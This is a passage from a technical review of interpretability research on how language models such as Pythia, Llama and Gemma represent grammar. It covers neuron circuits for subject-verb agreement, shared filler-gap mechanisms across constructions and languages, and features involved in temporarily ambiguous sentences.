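In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that most of the advantage of features came from how earlier work had defined and selected neurons. A transformer layer first computes thousands of neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter list of numbers that it adds to the running total. In the earlier comparison, the "neurons" were the numbers in that shorter list. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before mixing. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller on the same four types of sentence that Marks and colleagues had used. They suspect this is because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to take on distinct roles. No similar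 step acts separately on each number in the mixed output.

The remaining gap came from the way of choosing neurons. Activation patching has to run the model again for every part it tests, which is impractical with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching is a shortcut that needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to work out how a small change in each number would affect the output. It estimates every effect at once:

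```
estimated effect = (activation on the other sentence − activation on this one) × slope
```

The slope is how fast the model's preference changes as the activation starts to move. This estimate can be badly wrong when the relationship is curved. For example, Pythia's neurons use a nonlinear function called GELU, which turns an input of −1 into −0.16 and an input of 3 into 3.00, so going from −1 to 3 raises the output by about 3.15. But the slope at −1 is −0.083, and multiplying it by the change in input, 4, predicts that the output will fall by 0.33.

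Relevance patching, or RelP, introduced in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the formula but replaces the slope with the factor by which each nonlinear step multiplied its current input. In the example, GELU turned −1 into −0.16, so the factor is 0.16 and the predicted change is 4 × 0.16, a rise of about 0.63. That is still far too small, but it has the right sign. RelP also holds the weights in attention heads fixed at their values for the current input. The paper compares both shortcuts with real activation patching on a task where the model must work out who receives an object. For the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

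Marks and colleagues had already used integrated gradients, which improves on a single slope by averaging the slopes at ten points between the two activations, but requires more backward passes. RelP was about as good as integrated gradients at finding feature circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M, and better for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Using RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons, roughly the number of features they would have needed instead.

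This matters for safety work because neurons are part of the model itself. Nobody has to train an autoencoder to get them, and there is no unexplained error term. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits when the method saw only one sentence of each pair while choosing neurons, which would help with behaviours for which nobody can write minimal pairs. (They still needed pairs to test the circuits.)

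The result is harder to interpret than the number 200 suggests. That number counts a neuron once for each word where it matters, and it excludes the attention heads, which kept working normally during the test. Listing the neurons also reveals little about how they affect one another. When Arora and colleagues looked for the important connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

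### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao and colleagues looked for a circuit that a person could read, and in October 2026 they published one for agreement in pythia-1b that consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. They found it with sentence openings like "The guard near the doctors", made from 16 subject nouns and six prepositions, after which the model has to choose between a singular verb ("is", "was" or "has") and a plural one ("are", "were" or "have"). They used 400 minimal pairs to find the circuit and 192 others to test it.

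Yao and colleagues first tested each of the 128 heads at the last word before the verb and found that head 7 in layer 13 carried most of the information about grammatical number (the layers run from 0 to 15). They then ranked neurons with RelP and added by hand a few that another method had picked out, giving 21 candidates. They removed three of these one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose loss made the least difference. They acknowledge that this involved judgement calls, and they don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or the best possible.

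Here is how it handles "the keys to the cabinet are":

```
"keys"       ten neurons in layers 1–12 signal "plural"
   │
   │         head 7 in layer 13 copies the signal
   ▼
"cabinet"    eight neurons in layers 14–15 raise or lower
   │         the probability of each verb form
   ▼
"are"
```

Yao and colleagues recorded the activations of the ten neurons at the subject on 447 nouns, in both singular and plural, and on 144 words that are not nouns. All ten are strongly active on plural nouns and stay close to zero on singular nouns, verbs and adjectives. They detect plurals, and this part of the model represents "singular" as the absence of a plural signal. Six of the ten separate plurals from singulars better than any of the other 8,191 neurons in their layer.

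At the last word before the verb, the model has separate neurons for both numbers. Three of the eight help the correct verb. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 becomes active after a plural subject, raising "are", "were" and "have" and lowering "is", "was" and "has". Neuron 4146 in the same layer does the reverse after a singular subject, with help from neuron 6888. The other five work against the correct verb. These are the average activations of some neurons in the circuit:

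| Neuron | Position | Singular subject | Plural subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, no. 3793 | subject | −0.10 | 3.31 | signals "plural" |
| Layer 9, no. 5060 | subject | −0.11 | 3.55 | signals "plural" |
| Layer 14, no. 1160 | last word | −0.06 | 2.88 | promotes "are" |
| Layer 14, no. 4146 | last word | 1.67 | −0.05 | promotes "is" |
| Layer 15, no. 2511 | last word | −0.05 | 1.36 | opposes "are" |
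| Layer 15, no. 2305 | last word | 1.46 | −0.10 | opposes "is" |

Replacing all five opposing neurons with their averages increases the model's preference for the correct verb by about a quarter. Yao and colleagues kept these neurons because they wanted the circuit to represent what the model does, but they don't say why the model has them. The neurons may prevent overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving each word the right probability, and a model that is too sure of "are" is penalized heavily whenever the text continues with "is". Nobody has tested this explanation. Someone who looked only for neurons that help would have missed more than half of the circuit's neurons at this position.

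### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues score the circuit with two measures of their own, both based on what they call the agreement gap, G, which is the average of log(p(correct verb) / p(wrong verb)) over the original sentences. In pythia-1b, G is 3.48, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. If the model instead reads the other sentence of each pair, and the formula still treats the original sentence's verb as correct, the gap is −3.48.

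Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the researcher replaces the activations in the circuit with their averages. For the 18 neurons and the head, the gap falls to 0.76, so that the correct verb is only about twice as likely as the wrong one:

```
necessity = (G original − G ablated) / G original
          = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48
          = 78%
```

Sufficiency measures how far the model moves towards the other verb when the circuit's activations come from the other sentence. The model still reads "The guard near the doctors", but the circuit has the activations from "The guards near the doctors". The gap becomes −2.29, which means that the model now considers "are" about ten times as likely as "is":

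```
sufficiency = (G original − G swapped) / (G original − G other sentence)
            = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48)
            = 5.77 / 6.96
            = 83%
```

The denominator is twice as large here because a complete success would take the model from 3.48 all the way to −3.48.

Yao and colleagues did the same with every neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and layers 14 and 15 at the last word, which is where the circuit's neurons are. Together with the head, these neurons reach 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency. The circuit does almost as well with about one six-thousandth of the neurons, but it leaves out other parts of the model that contribute to agreement, including a weaker second head.

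Necessity is similar to completeness, since both involve removing the circuit. Sufficiency is an easier test than faithfulness in one important respect, because Yao and colleagues leave the rest of the model running instead of averaging it out. The rest of the model can still recognise words and build up the sentence's meaning, so the circuit only has to control the choice of verb. They chose this measure because it is hard to say what should count as the rest of the model when the circuit is one head and a few neurons.

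The circuit sizes in these studies are not directly comparable. Marks and colleagues needed 1,500 neurons in a much smaller model, partly because they counted different things as neurons and averaged out the remaining parts they were testing. The 18 neurons in pythia-1b were not tested under those conditions.

In a further test, Yao and colleagues left the circuit's 18 neurons alone and replaced the activations of all other neurons in the same places with activations from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa. If those other neurons carried much information about number, the gap should have shrunk. It barely changed, at 3.54 compared with 3.48 in the untouched model. So among the neurons in these places, the 18 do seem to be the ones that matter for number.

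### One direction in one head

Head 7 in layer 13 accounts for much of the circuit's effect. Even without the 18 neurons, it has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%.

The head's output before its final mixing step is a list of 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping values along it changes the verb, to find out how many of these dimensions the model needs for number. It needs one. The head's output along a single direction has a necessity and a sufficiency of about 71% each, slightly more than the whole head:

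| Part of the head's output | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The one direction | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| The other 255 | 3.64 | −5% | 3.71 | −3% |

This method can also create a link that the model didn't have, so the result needs a check. The best check is in the last row, where changing the other 255 dimensions doesn't affect agreement, except that the gap grows a little. If grammatical number were spread over the head's output and the method had merely forced one direction to control the verb, changing those dimensions should also affect agreement. Three runs of the search from different starting points also gave almost identical scores.

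This is the closest anyone has come to the kind of result Futrell and Mahowald imagined, a neuron for c-command, and Mahowald helped discover this circuit. But the direction represents something simpler than c-command. It encodes only whether a word is singular or plural, after the attention head has already found the correct word.

### Beyond the sentences used to find it

A circuit found with one type of sentence might work only on that type, so Yao and colleagues also tested theirs on three other types and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They paired each WikiText sentence with one they wrote themselves.

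| Sentence type | Example | Gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The walls of the nave | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

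The circuit does better on subject relative clauses than on the sentences used to find it. The WikiText result is the most reassuring because those sentences are much more varied. In one of them, "of ionizing radiation on Io, Europa, and Ganymede" separates the subject from its verb. The circuit is weakest on simple sentences, where the subject is the last word before the verb, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's number to a later word. Finlayson and colleagues had found that GPT-2 also treats such sentences differently.

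The circuit's sufficiency also changed little with new words. It was 82% with 13 subjects not used to find the circuit, such as "lawyer" and "painter", and 85% with 36 new verbs, such as "runs" and "run". With added adjectives or an opening phrase like "At the office", it was between 81% and 88%.

An adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowers the circuit's sufficiency to 42%. Swapping the circuit's activations then no longer reverses the model's choice. The gap falls from 3.70 to 0.56, so the original verb remains more likely. The model still handles these sentences well. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only directly after a noun phrase (a noun and everything that modifies it, such as "the guard that the doctor liked"). If so, other neurons must take over after an adverb. Nobody could have predicted the circuit's failure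 after an adverb from the circuit and the first four types of sentence.

The circuit also doesn't explain how head 7 finds the subject, which is the part of agreement that requires grammar. It explains only what happens to the subject's number after pythia-1b has picked the subject. The ten neurons at "keys" detect plural nouns, not subjects, so they should respond to "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets" too. They also can't point the head to a singular subject, since they react to "key" much as they would to an adjective. Something else in the model must make the head take its information from the right noun. In the recurrent network, this may be partly the role of unit 1150, and in Pythia-70M it may be the role of the features that detect the edges of a clause.

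## Whether different constructions and languages share one mechanism

The circuit in pythia-1b covers one rule of English, and BLiMP alone tests 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. If many constructions share one mechanism, explaining it once explains much of what a model does with grammar. If every construction has its own, researchers have to start again for each construction in each language.

Linguists expect different constructions to have a good deal in common. Most theories treat "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" as two cases of the filler-gap dependency, because in both a listener understands an earlier phrase as the object of "ate". A model's output can't show whether the model uses one mechanism for both, since two separate mechanisms could also produce the right words.

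### Learning a direction and swapping along it

Distributed alignment search, which Yao and colleagues used to find the number direction in one attention head, suits this question because researchers can learn a direction from one construction and try it on another. The method starts from a minimal pair:

| | Sentence opening | Expected next word |
|---|---|---|
| Source | I know who the man liked | a full stop |
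| Base | I know that the man liked | him |

The researcher picks one layer and one word, such as "man", and records the model's activations there for both sentences. Call these lists of numbers s (source) and b (base). The method then moves b along a direction a, a list of the same size with length 1, until it matches s in that direction:

```
new b = b + (s·a − b·a) × a
```

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives a list's position along a. Here is the calculation for activations with only two numbers:

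```
a = (0.6, 0.8)
b = (2, 1)      b·a = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2
s = (1, 8)      s·a = 1 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 7

new b = (2, 1) + (7 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)
```

The new list has the source's value along a, which is 7, and keeps the base's value in the direction at right angles to a. The model then continues from the changed activations. At first a is arbitrary, and the swap has little effect. Training adjusts a but leaves the model unchanged. It aims to make the source's continuation, a full stop, more probable after "I know that the man liked".

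The researcher then measures the effect on new sentences by comparing the odds of the two continuations before and after the swap. If before the swap "him" was 8 times as likely as the full stop, and after it the full stop is 4 times as likely as "him", the odds have shifted by a factor of 32. The score is the natural logarithm of this factor, about 3.5, and a swap that changes nothing scores 0.

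Suppose the direction represents "a filler has appeared, but its gap has not". If the model uses the same information in other constructions, swapping along the same direction should also make it predict a gap after "It was clear that the man liked". If the model has a separate mechanism for such sentences, the swap should have little effect on that prediction.

### Seven constructions with a gap

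Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran this test on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used seven constructions:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him |
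| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

In one experiment, the researchers trained directions on six constructions, then tested them on the seventh and on two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other had the same two possible continuations, a full stop or "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object ("liked") or not ("ran"). A direction that only affected whether the model predicted a full stop would have worked on this control too.

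The directions carried over to the construction left out of training. At every word from the filler to the verb, they had a significantly larger effect on that construction than on either control. The effect was weaker when the training sentences were about people ("who") and the test sentences were about things ("what"), even within one construction. Standard accounts of filler-gap dependencies don't distinguish people from things, so the shared direction is less abstract than the linguists' rule.

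Boguraev and colleagues then trained on one construction at a time to see which constructions' mechanisms transfer to others, and which constructions receive them. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and more common ones tended, weakly, to be the source of more. Transfer into pseudo-clefts, which are rare, was particularly strong. Their explanation is that rare constructions appear too seldom in training for a model to develop a robust mechanism for each, so it reuses one developed for a common construction. This is encouraging for interpretability, because rare behaviours, for which examples are hardest to find, may depend on mechanisms that also produce common ones.

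Two constructions don't fit this pattern. Topicalization is rare but received little from the others, and relative clauses were the most frequent of the seven but passed little on to them. Boguraev and colleagues note that both differ from the others in several ways, including the kind of word that serves as the filler. Those differences may explain the exceptions, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of similarity.

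Directions found in one-clause sentences also worked less well in longer ones like "I know who the nurse said the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered by "liked". The early success was expected, because nothing before "said" shows that a second clause is coming. A filler-gap dependency can cross several clauses, so a mechanism that represented it in full generality would keep working at "said".

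### From a shared direction to shared heads

Two constructions could share a direction even if different attention heads put the information there. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore patched individual heads and neuron layers in pythia-1b. They used the same seven types of construction, a vocabulary of over 4,000 words, and a control task in which the model must name the country a capital city belongs to.

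The same few heads mattered in all the filler-gap constructions, especially heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9. Early neuron layers process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later neuron layers turn it into a prediction. The control had a different pattern. Kumon and Yanaka also found localised, shared mechanisms in larger Pythia models and in two versions of Google's Gemma 3, where the relevant heads are in earlier layers.

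Their second test case, words like "ever" and "any", had the opposite result. These words are acceptable only in certain contexts, which linguists say "license" them. "No student has ever" is fine, but "The student has ever" is not. Questions, conditionals, superlatives and "only" also license them. Some linguists have tried to find one property that all these contexts share, and others doubt that there is one. In pythia-1b, the important heads and neuron layers differed between contexts. After "no", for example, the information moved to the end of the sentence opening in earlier layers than in other contexts. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that licensing depends on both meaning and structure, in a mixture that varies between contexts.

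They then tested whether the three filler-gap heads affect other sentences by multiplying the heads' output by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and running the model on BLiMP. Stronger output improved or preserved accuracy on filler-gap sentences, including types they had not used to find the heads. It did not noticeably help with "ever" and "any", and it helped with subject-verb agreement only where another phrase separates the subject from its verb.

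This last result may bear on how head 7 in layer 13 finds the right noun, which Yao and colleagues' circuit does not explain. Kumon and Yanaka suspect that their three heads track hierarchical structure in general. These heads are in earlier layers of the same model, so they could supply part of the missing step. Patching them while measuring what the later head attends to would test this.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested distributed alignment search by training directions on one set of words and one sentence template, then applying them to different words in a different template. The directions failed to generalise, although activation patching gave nearly the same results for both sets. This fits the objection that a flexible enough alignment can find almost anything. Support from a second method, which involves no training, therefore strengthens the case for a shared filler-gap mechanism.

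### Sentences that block a gap

A shared filler-gap mechanism still needs limits. For example, "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" is not acceptable English. Linguists call "the claim that humans need" an island, because a filler outside it cannot belong to a gap inside it. The same island blocks clefts ("It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need"), topicalization ("Syntax, engineers ignore the claim that humans need"), and sentences that look quite different, such as "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". This parallel is one of the main reasons linguists think people have one underlying representation for all these constructions.

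In *LLMs are not children* (2026), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the linguists Lidz and Howitt object that language models miss the parallel between constructions. They accept that models respond to islands in embedded questions such as "I know what…", though less reliably than people do. But they argue that a model with the general rule would apply it to every construction, and that models don't do this even with far more text than a child ever hears. They also say that models draw contradictory conclusions, sometimes treating evidence that one construction obeys an island as evidence that another does not.

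They rely on an experiment in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), in which Howitt, Nair and colleagues gave models extra training on one construction and tested them on others. Boguraev and colleagues note that these models were recurrent networks. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) describes earlier evidence that such networks respect some islands and not others, though this inconsistency may not carry over to transformers. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) summarises the wider evidence as largely positive for models with ordinary amounts of training, except that they miss known exceptions to islands. Models trained on only 10 to 100 million words, which is closer to a child's experience, fail on at least two types.

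The best evidence on what happens inside a transformer comes from *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026), which studies islands that arise when "and" joins two verb phrases. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, but "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, and many sentences fall in between. Across 33 such verb phrases, the judgments of 25 models correlated with people's ratings, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.80.

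Boguraev and Mahowald trained a direction on ordinary questions without "and" in GPT-2, pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b, then applied it to these sentences. The more strongly a model predicted a gap, the better the direction worked. They conclude that the models use their usual filler-gap mechanism in these sentences too, and that something blocks it to varying degrees.

To find the block, they trained a second set of directions to turn clearly unacceptable sentences into acceptable ones. Sentences with intermediate acceptability tended to have intermediate values along these directions, even when those sentences weren't used in training. They also ran 100,000 short pieces of unrelated text through GPT-2. Phrases like "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable end of one direction, and phrases like "meat and bread" fell near the other end. The model may therefore distinguish an "and" that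 links the steps of one event from an "and" that makes a list. They describe the analysis of unrelated text as qualitative and noisy, and they can't rule out that the direction reflects a simpler cue, such as whether the first verb takes an object.

This weakens Lidz and Howitt's objection but doesn't answer it. Boguraev and Mahowald examined one kind of island, in embedded questions, and did not test whether the same block operates in clefts or topicalization. Lidz and Howitt already grant that models do fairly well on embedded questions. Strengthening Kumon and Yanaka's three heads did not noticeably improve performance on islands. A model could well have one mechanism for linking fillers to gaps and several unrelated ones for blocking the link.

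### Three kinds of agreement

In English, a verb agrees with its subject, a determiner with its noun ("these keys"), and a pronoun like "themselves" with the phrase it refers to. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models use the same parts for all three kinds of agreement. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 BLiMP contrasts.

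Their method comes from brain imaging, where researchers locate a face area by comparing the brain's response to faces and to other objects. For each contrast, they ran a model on 1,000 grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts. They recorded every unit, meaning each number in a layer's output, at the last word and kept the 1% whose size differed most reliably between the two sets. When they split the sentences in half and repeated the search on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the contrast.

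Setting the chosen units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 and 12.7 in Mistral, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek, where these units apparently matter little.

They then compared the units for different contrasts. The table gives the average share of units in common:

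| Type of agreement | With contrasts of the same type | With other types of agreement | With the rest of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Pronoun and antecedent | 23% | 15% | 6% |

Agreement is the most cohesive category, and its three types share more units with one another than with other kinds of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also looked for units that respond when one noun or verb replaces another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but breaks no grammatical rule. These units had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between types of agreement. The study also did not test whether removing only the shared units impairs performance on all three types, so the overlap does not yet show that agreement depends on them.

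No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 contrasts, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues take as evidence against a general grammar module. Filler-gap contrasts had only 13% of their units in common, and island contrasts 5%. The filler-gap figure may be compatible with Kumon and Yanaka's shared heads, because the two studies measure different things. The heads carry information that the model needs to predict a gap, whereas the units respond, at the last word, to an error in the sentence. A model could use one mechanism to predict gaps and still respond differently to different errors. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that looking at single units can miss structure that is spread over many of them.

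### From English to Italian

Many models learn dozens of languages in the same training run, and an explanation that held for all of them would save even more work. Gemma 3 uses some of the same units for agreement in different languages. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found an overlap of about 10% between agreement contrasts in English and Russian, and about 2% between English and Chinese. For subject-verb agreement alone, Serbo-Croatian and Czech share 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton share none. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar tend to share more units, with a correlation of 0.46.

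Units that overlap across languages might still have different functions in each. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this by learning a direction in one language and swapping activations along it in another. For example, they learned a direction from "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", then checked whether swapping along it in the Italian equivalents changes the model's choice between "è" ("is") and "sono" ("are"). They tested number agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and filler-gap dependencies. The study covers fifteen languages, though not every construction exists in all of them, and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

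The directions worked across languages in every model and for all three constructions. They had significantly less effect on other constructions, and when the researchers replaced the possible next words with unrelated, ungrammatical ones. The second control matters because this method can teach a model arbitrary pairings. Boguraev and colleagues also tried new grammatical continuations for number agreement and filler-gap dependencies, and transfer mostly stayed above the controls. This partly answers Kumon and Yanaka's worry about overfitting, though it is an easier test than theirs because the sentence beginnings stayed the same.

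Similar languages had stronger transfer here too, wherever in the sentence the swap took place. Model size had no significant effect on its own, although Boguraev and colleagues had expected smaller models to share more across languages because they have less room for separate mechanisms. The amount of training text in a language also explained little. Languages with the strongest transfer to others also tended to receive the most, and their grammar typically resembles that of many other languages. With 7 to 13 languages per comparison, the researchers call this last pattern suggestive.

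Boguraev and colleagues cite two studies that used other methods and also found mechanisms shared across languages. *On the similarity of circuits across languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found grammatical circuits common to English and Spanish. *Large language models share representations of latent grammatical concepts across typologically diverse languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found shared circuits made of features.

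A shared direction does not establish a shared procedure. Arabic, for instance, has a singular, a plural, and a dual form for exactly two things. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the dual might disrupt a direction learned from English. Their method would detect weaker transfer but would not show that the third category caused it.

### Grammar and everything else

If a model handled grammar in its own part, separate from facts and reasoning, researchers could at least study that part alone. Some neuroscientists believe that the human brain has a separate network for language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for an equivalent in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025).

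They chose five tasks that concern the form of language. These were subject-verb agreement, choosing between "he" and "she", choosing between "never" and "ever", naming categories ("Roses are a type of…"), and forming the plural of invented words like "trult". Another five tasks concerned facts and reasoning, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task and model, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between attention heads and neuron layers, with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Agreement needed only 0.7% of a model's connections on average, the least of any task.

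They first measured the overlap between each pair of circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and 20 in common, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. The median across all pairs of tasks was also 0.11. Pairs of language-form tasks overlapped slightly more, at 0.15, but even simple arithmetic and repeating random tokens had an average overlap of 0.09 with the language-form tasks. Every neuron layer appeared in every circuit, and connections between these layers were most of the connections that all the circuits shared. By this measure, models have no separate region for grammar.

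The second measure was whether one task's circuit can do another task when the rest of the model receives activations from a contrasting input.

| Circuit from | Tested on | Median faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One language-form task | Another language-form task | 0.11 |
| One fact or reasoning task | Another fact or reasoning task | 0.14 |
| One kind of task | The other kind | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

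The two kinds of task do separate on this measure. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five language-form tasks fell into one group. The grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or individual neurons. Hanna and colleagues consider this measure at least as informative as overlap because it gives more weight to the most important connections.

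The two measures can disagree because a few shared connections may account for most of the performance of two circuits that otherwise differ. But a faithfulness of 0.11 means that a circuit for one language-form task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. A full explanation of the agreement circuit would still leave most of the model's handling of "ever" unexplained.

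## How models handle temporarily ambiguous sentences

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b operates after the model has found the subject. Some sentence openings have two possible structures with different subjects, and a model has to predict the next word before the correct structure is clear.

Most readers who see "After the politician signed the bill" assume that the politician signed the bill, and expect a comma and a new clause. But the sentence could continue with "was sent to the archive". Then "the bill" is the subject of "was sent", and what the politician signed is left unstated. Linguists call this a garden path sentence because it first leads readers to the wrong structure.

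In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) used temporarily ambiguous sentences to test whether models use grammar or shallower cues to choose between readings. They also asked whether a model represents one reading or several, and what happens to the wrong reading once the sentence rules it out.

### Two readings of one opening

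They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, in which Marks and colleagues had found feature circuits for agreement. Their 72 openings were of three types:

| Type | Opening | First reading and next word | Second reading and next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "signed" | After the politician signed the bill | The politician signed the bill (comma) | The bill is the subject of a new clause ("was") |
| "knew" | The guitarist knew the song | The guitarist knew the song (full stop) | The guitarist knew something about the song ("was") |
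| "brought" | The woman brought the mail | The woman brought the mail (full stop) | Someone brought the woman the mail ("was") |

The probabilities of the two next words show roughly which reading a model favours. As a check, Hanna and Mueller replaced "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, or "arrived", which can't take one. Both models' preferences moved in the right direction.

With the ambiguous verbs, both models favoured the first reading of "signed" sentences and the second reading of "knew" sentences. Consistent with this, *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) describes people slowing down less when a "knew" sentence turns out to have the second structure. Hanna and Mueller left "brought" sentences out of most of the analysis because Pythia gave both continuations little probability.

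### Detectors for words and for clauses

To find the features behind these preferences, Hanna and Mueller used Marks and colleagues' method to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference between the two probabilities. They kept the features with the largest effects and labelled each one by hand after looking at text on which it was most active.

| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
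|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "signed" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "knew" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "signed" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "knew" | 179 | 0.07 |

The score of 3.48 means the circuit's preference is about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, probably because the circuit lacks many features that weaken this preference. Getting close to the ideal score of 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The labels therefore describe only some of the mechanism's most influential features.

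The vast majority of the features in Pythia's circuits respond to a single word, such as "the", and are in its earliest layers. Grammatical features are a minority and are mostly in the upper layers, though Hanna and Mueller don't give a total for each kind. One feature in layer 4 is active wherever a subordinate clause could end. In the "signed" example, that is "bill" on the first reading and "signed" on the second. Another in that layer detects objects, and one in layer 3 detects the subjects of clauses like "the song was too long". Hanna and Mueller could not interpret a further group, which is active on almost any text or seemingly at random.

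Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models use both grammar and spurious cues. For example, the word "the" fits both readings equally well, yet a feature that detects it affects which reading the model prefers. But counting grammatical and spurious features doesn't show how much each kind contributes. Any grammatical mechanism has to start from words, and a feature's estimated effect includes its influence through later features. A detector for "the" might matter only because it helps a later feature recognise an object. Hanna and Mueller did not test what the connections between features do, so they can't tell whether the detector contributes to a grammatical mechanism in this way or is a real shortcut.

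Finding a clause detector in a circuit does not show that the model relies on it alone. If a shallow cue usually favors the same word as the clause detector, the model can use both to predict the right word. It may then make mistakes on sentences where the cue and the grammar disagree, and researchers could not predict those mistakes from the clause detector alone.

### Turning the features up and down

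Hanna and Mueller next tested whether changing the grammatical features could change a model's preference. In Pythia's "signed" sentences, they set subject detectors to 2.0 and object detectors to 0 at the last noun. They also set the features for clause endings to 2.0 at the verb and 0 at the noun. Pythia now gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Similar changes also reversed its preference in "knew" sentences, whereas changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on about 15,900 further sentences, even though the features came from only 24 sentences of each type.

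The intervention also reversed both preferences in Gemma, but less cleanly. In "knew" sentences, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.0005% to 0.4%, and the probability of "was" fell to about one in a billion. The full stop was now more likely than "was", but more than 99% of the probability went to other words.

Forcing a feature to a high value can also produce effects that the feature never has in normal use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on names the model doesn't know. Turning the feature up far enough makes the model decline to answer questions, but at the values it takes on real questions, it barely changes the model's behaviour.

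They propose copying a feature's natural value from one sentence to a matched one instead. They tested 147 of the agreement features that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia-70M this way, and the features passed. Copying their values reproduced much of the difference between singular and plural subjects, although the result depended on how they wrote the values into the model.

Hanna and Mueller did not run this test. On their ambiguous sentences, the grammatical features had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, well below 2.0. Their intervention shows that the features can control Pythia's choice. The ranking starts from the features' natural activations, so it is better evidence that Pythia normally uses them, but it relies on estimated effects.

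### Both readings at once

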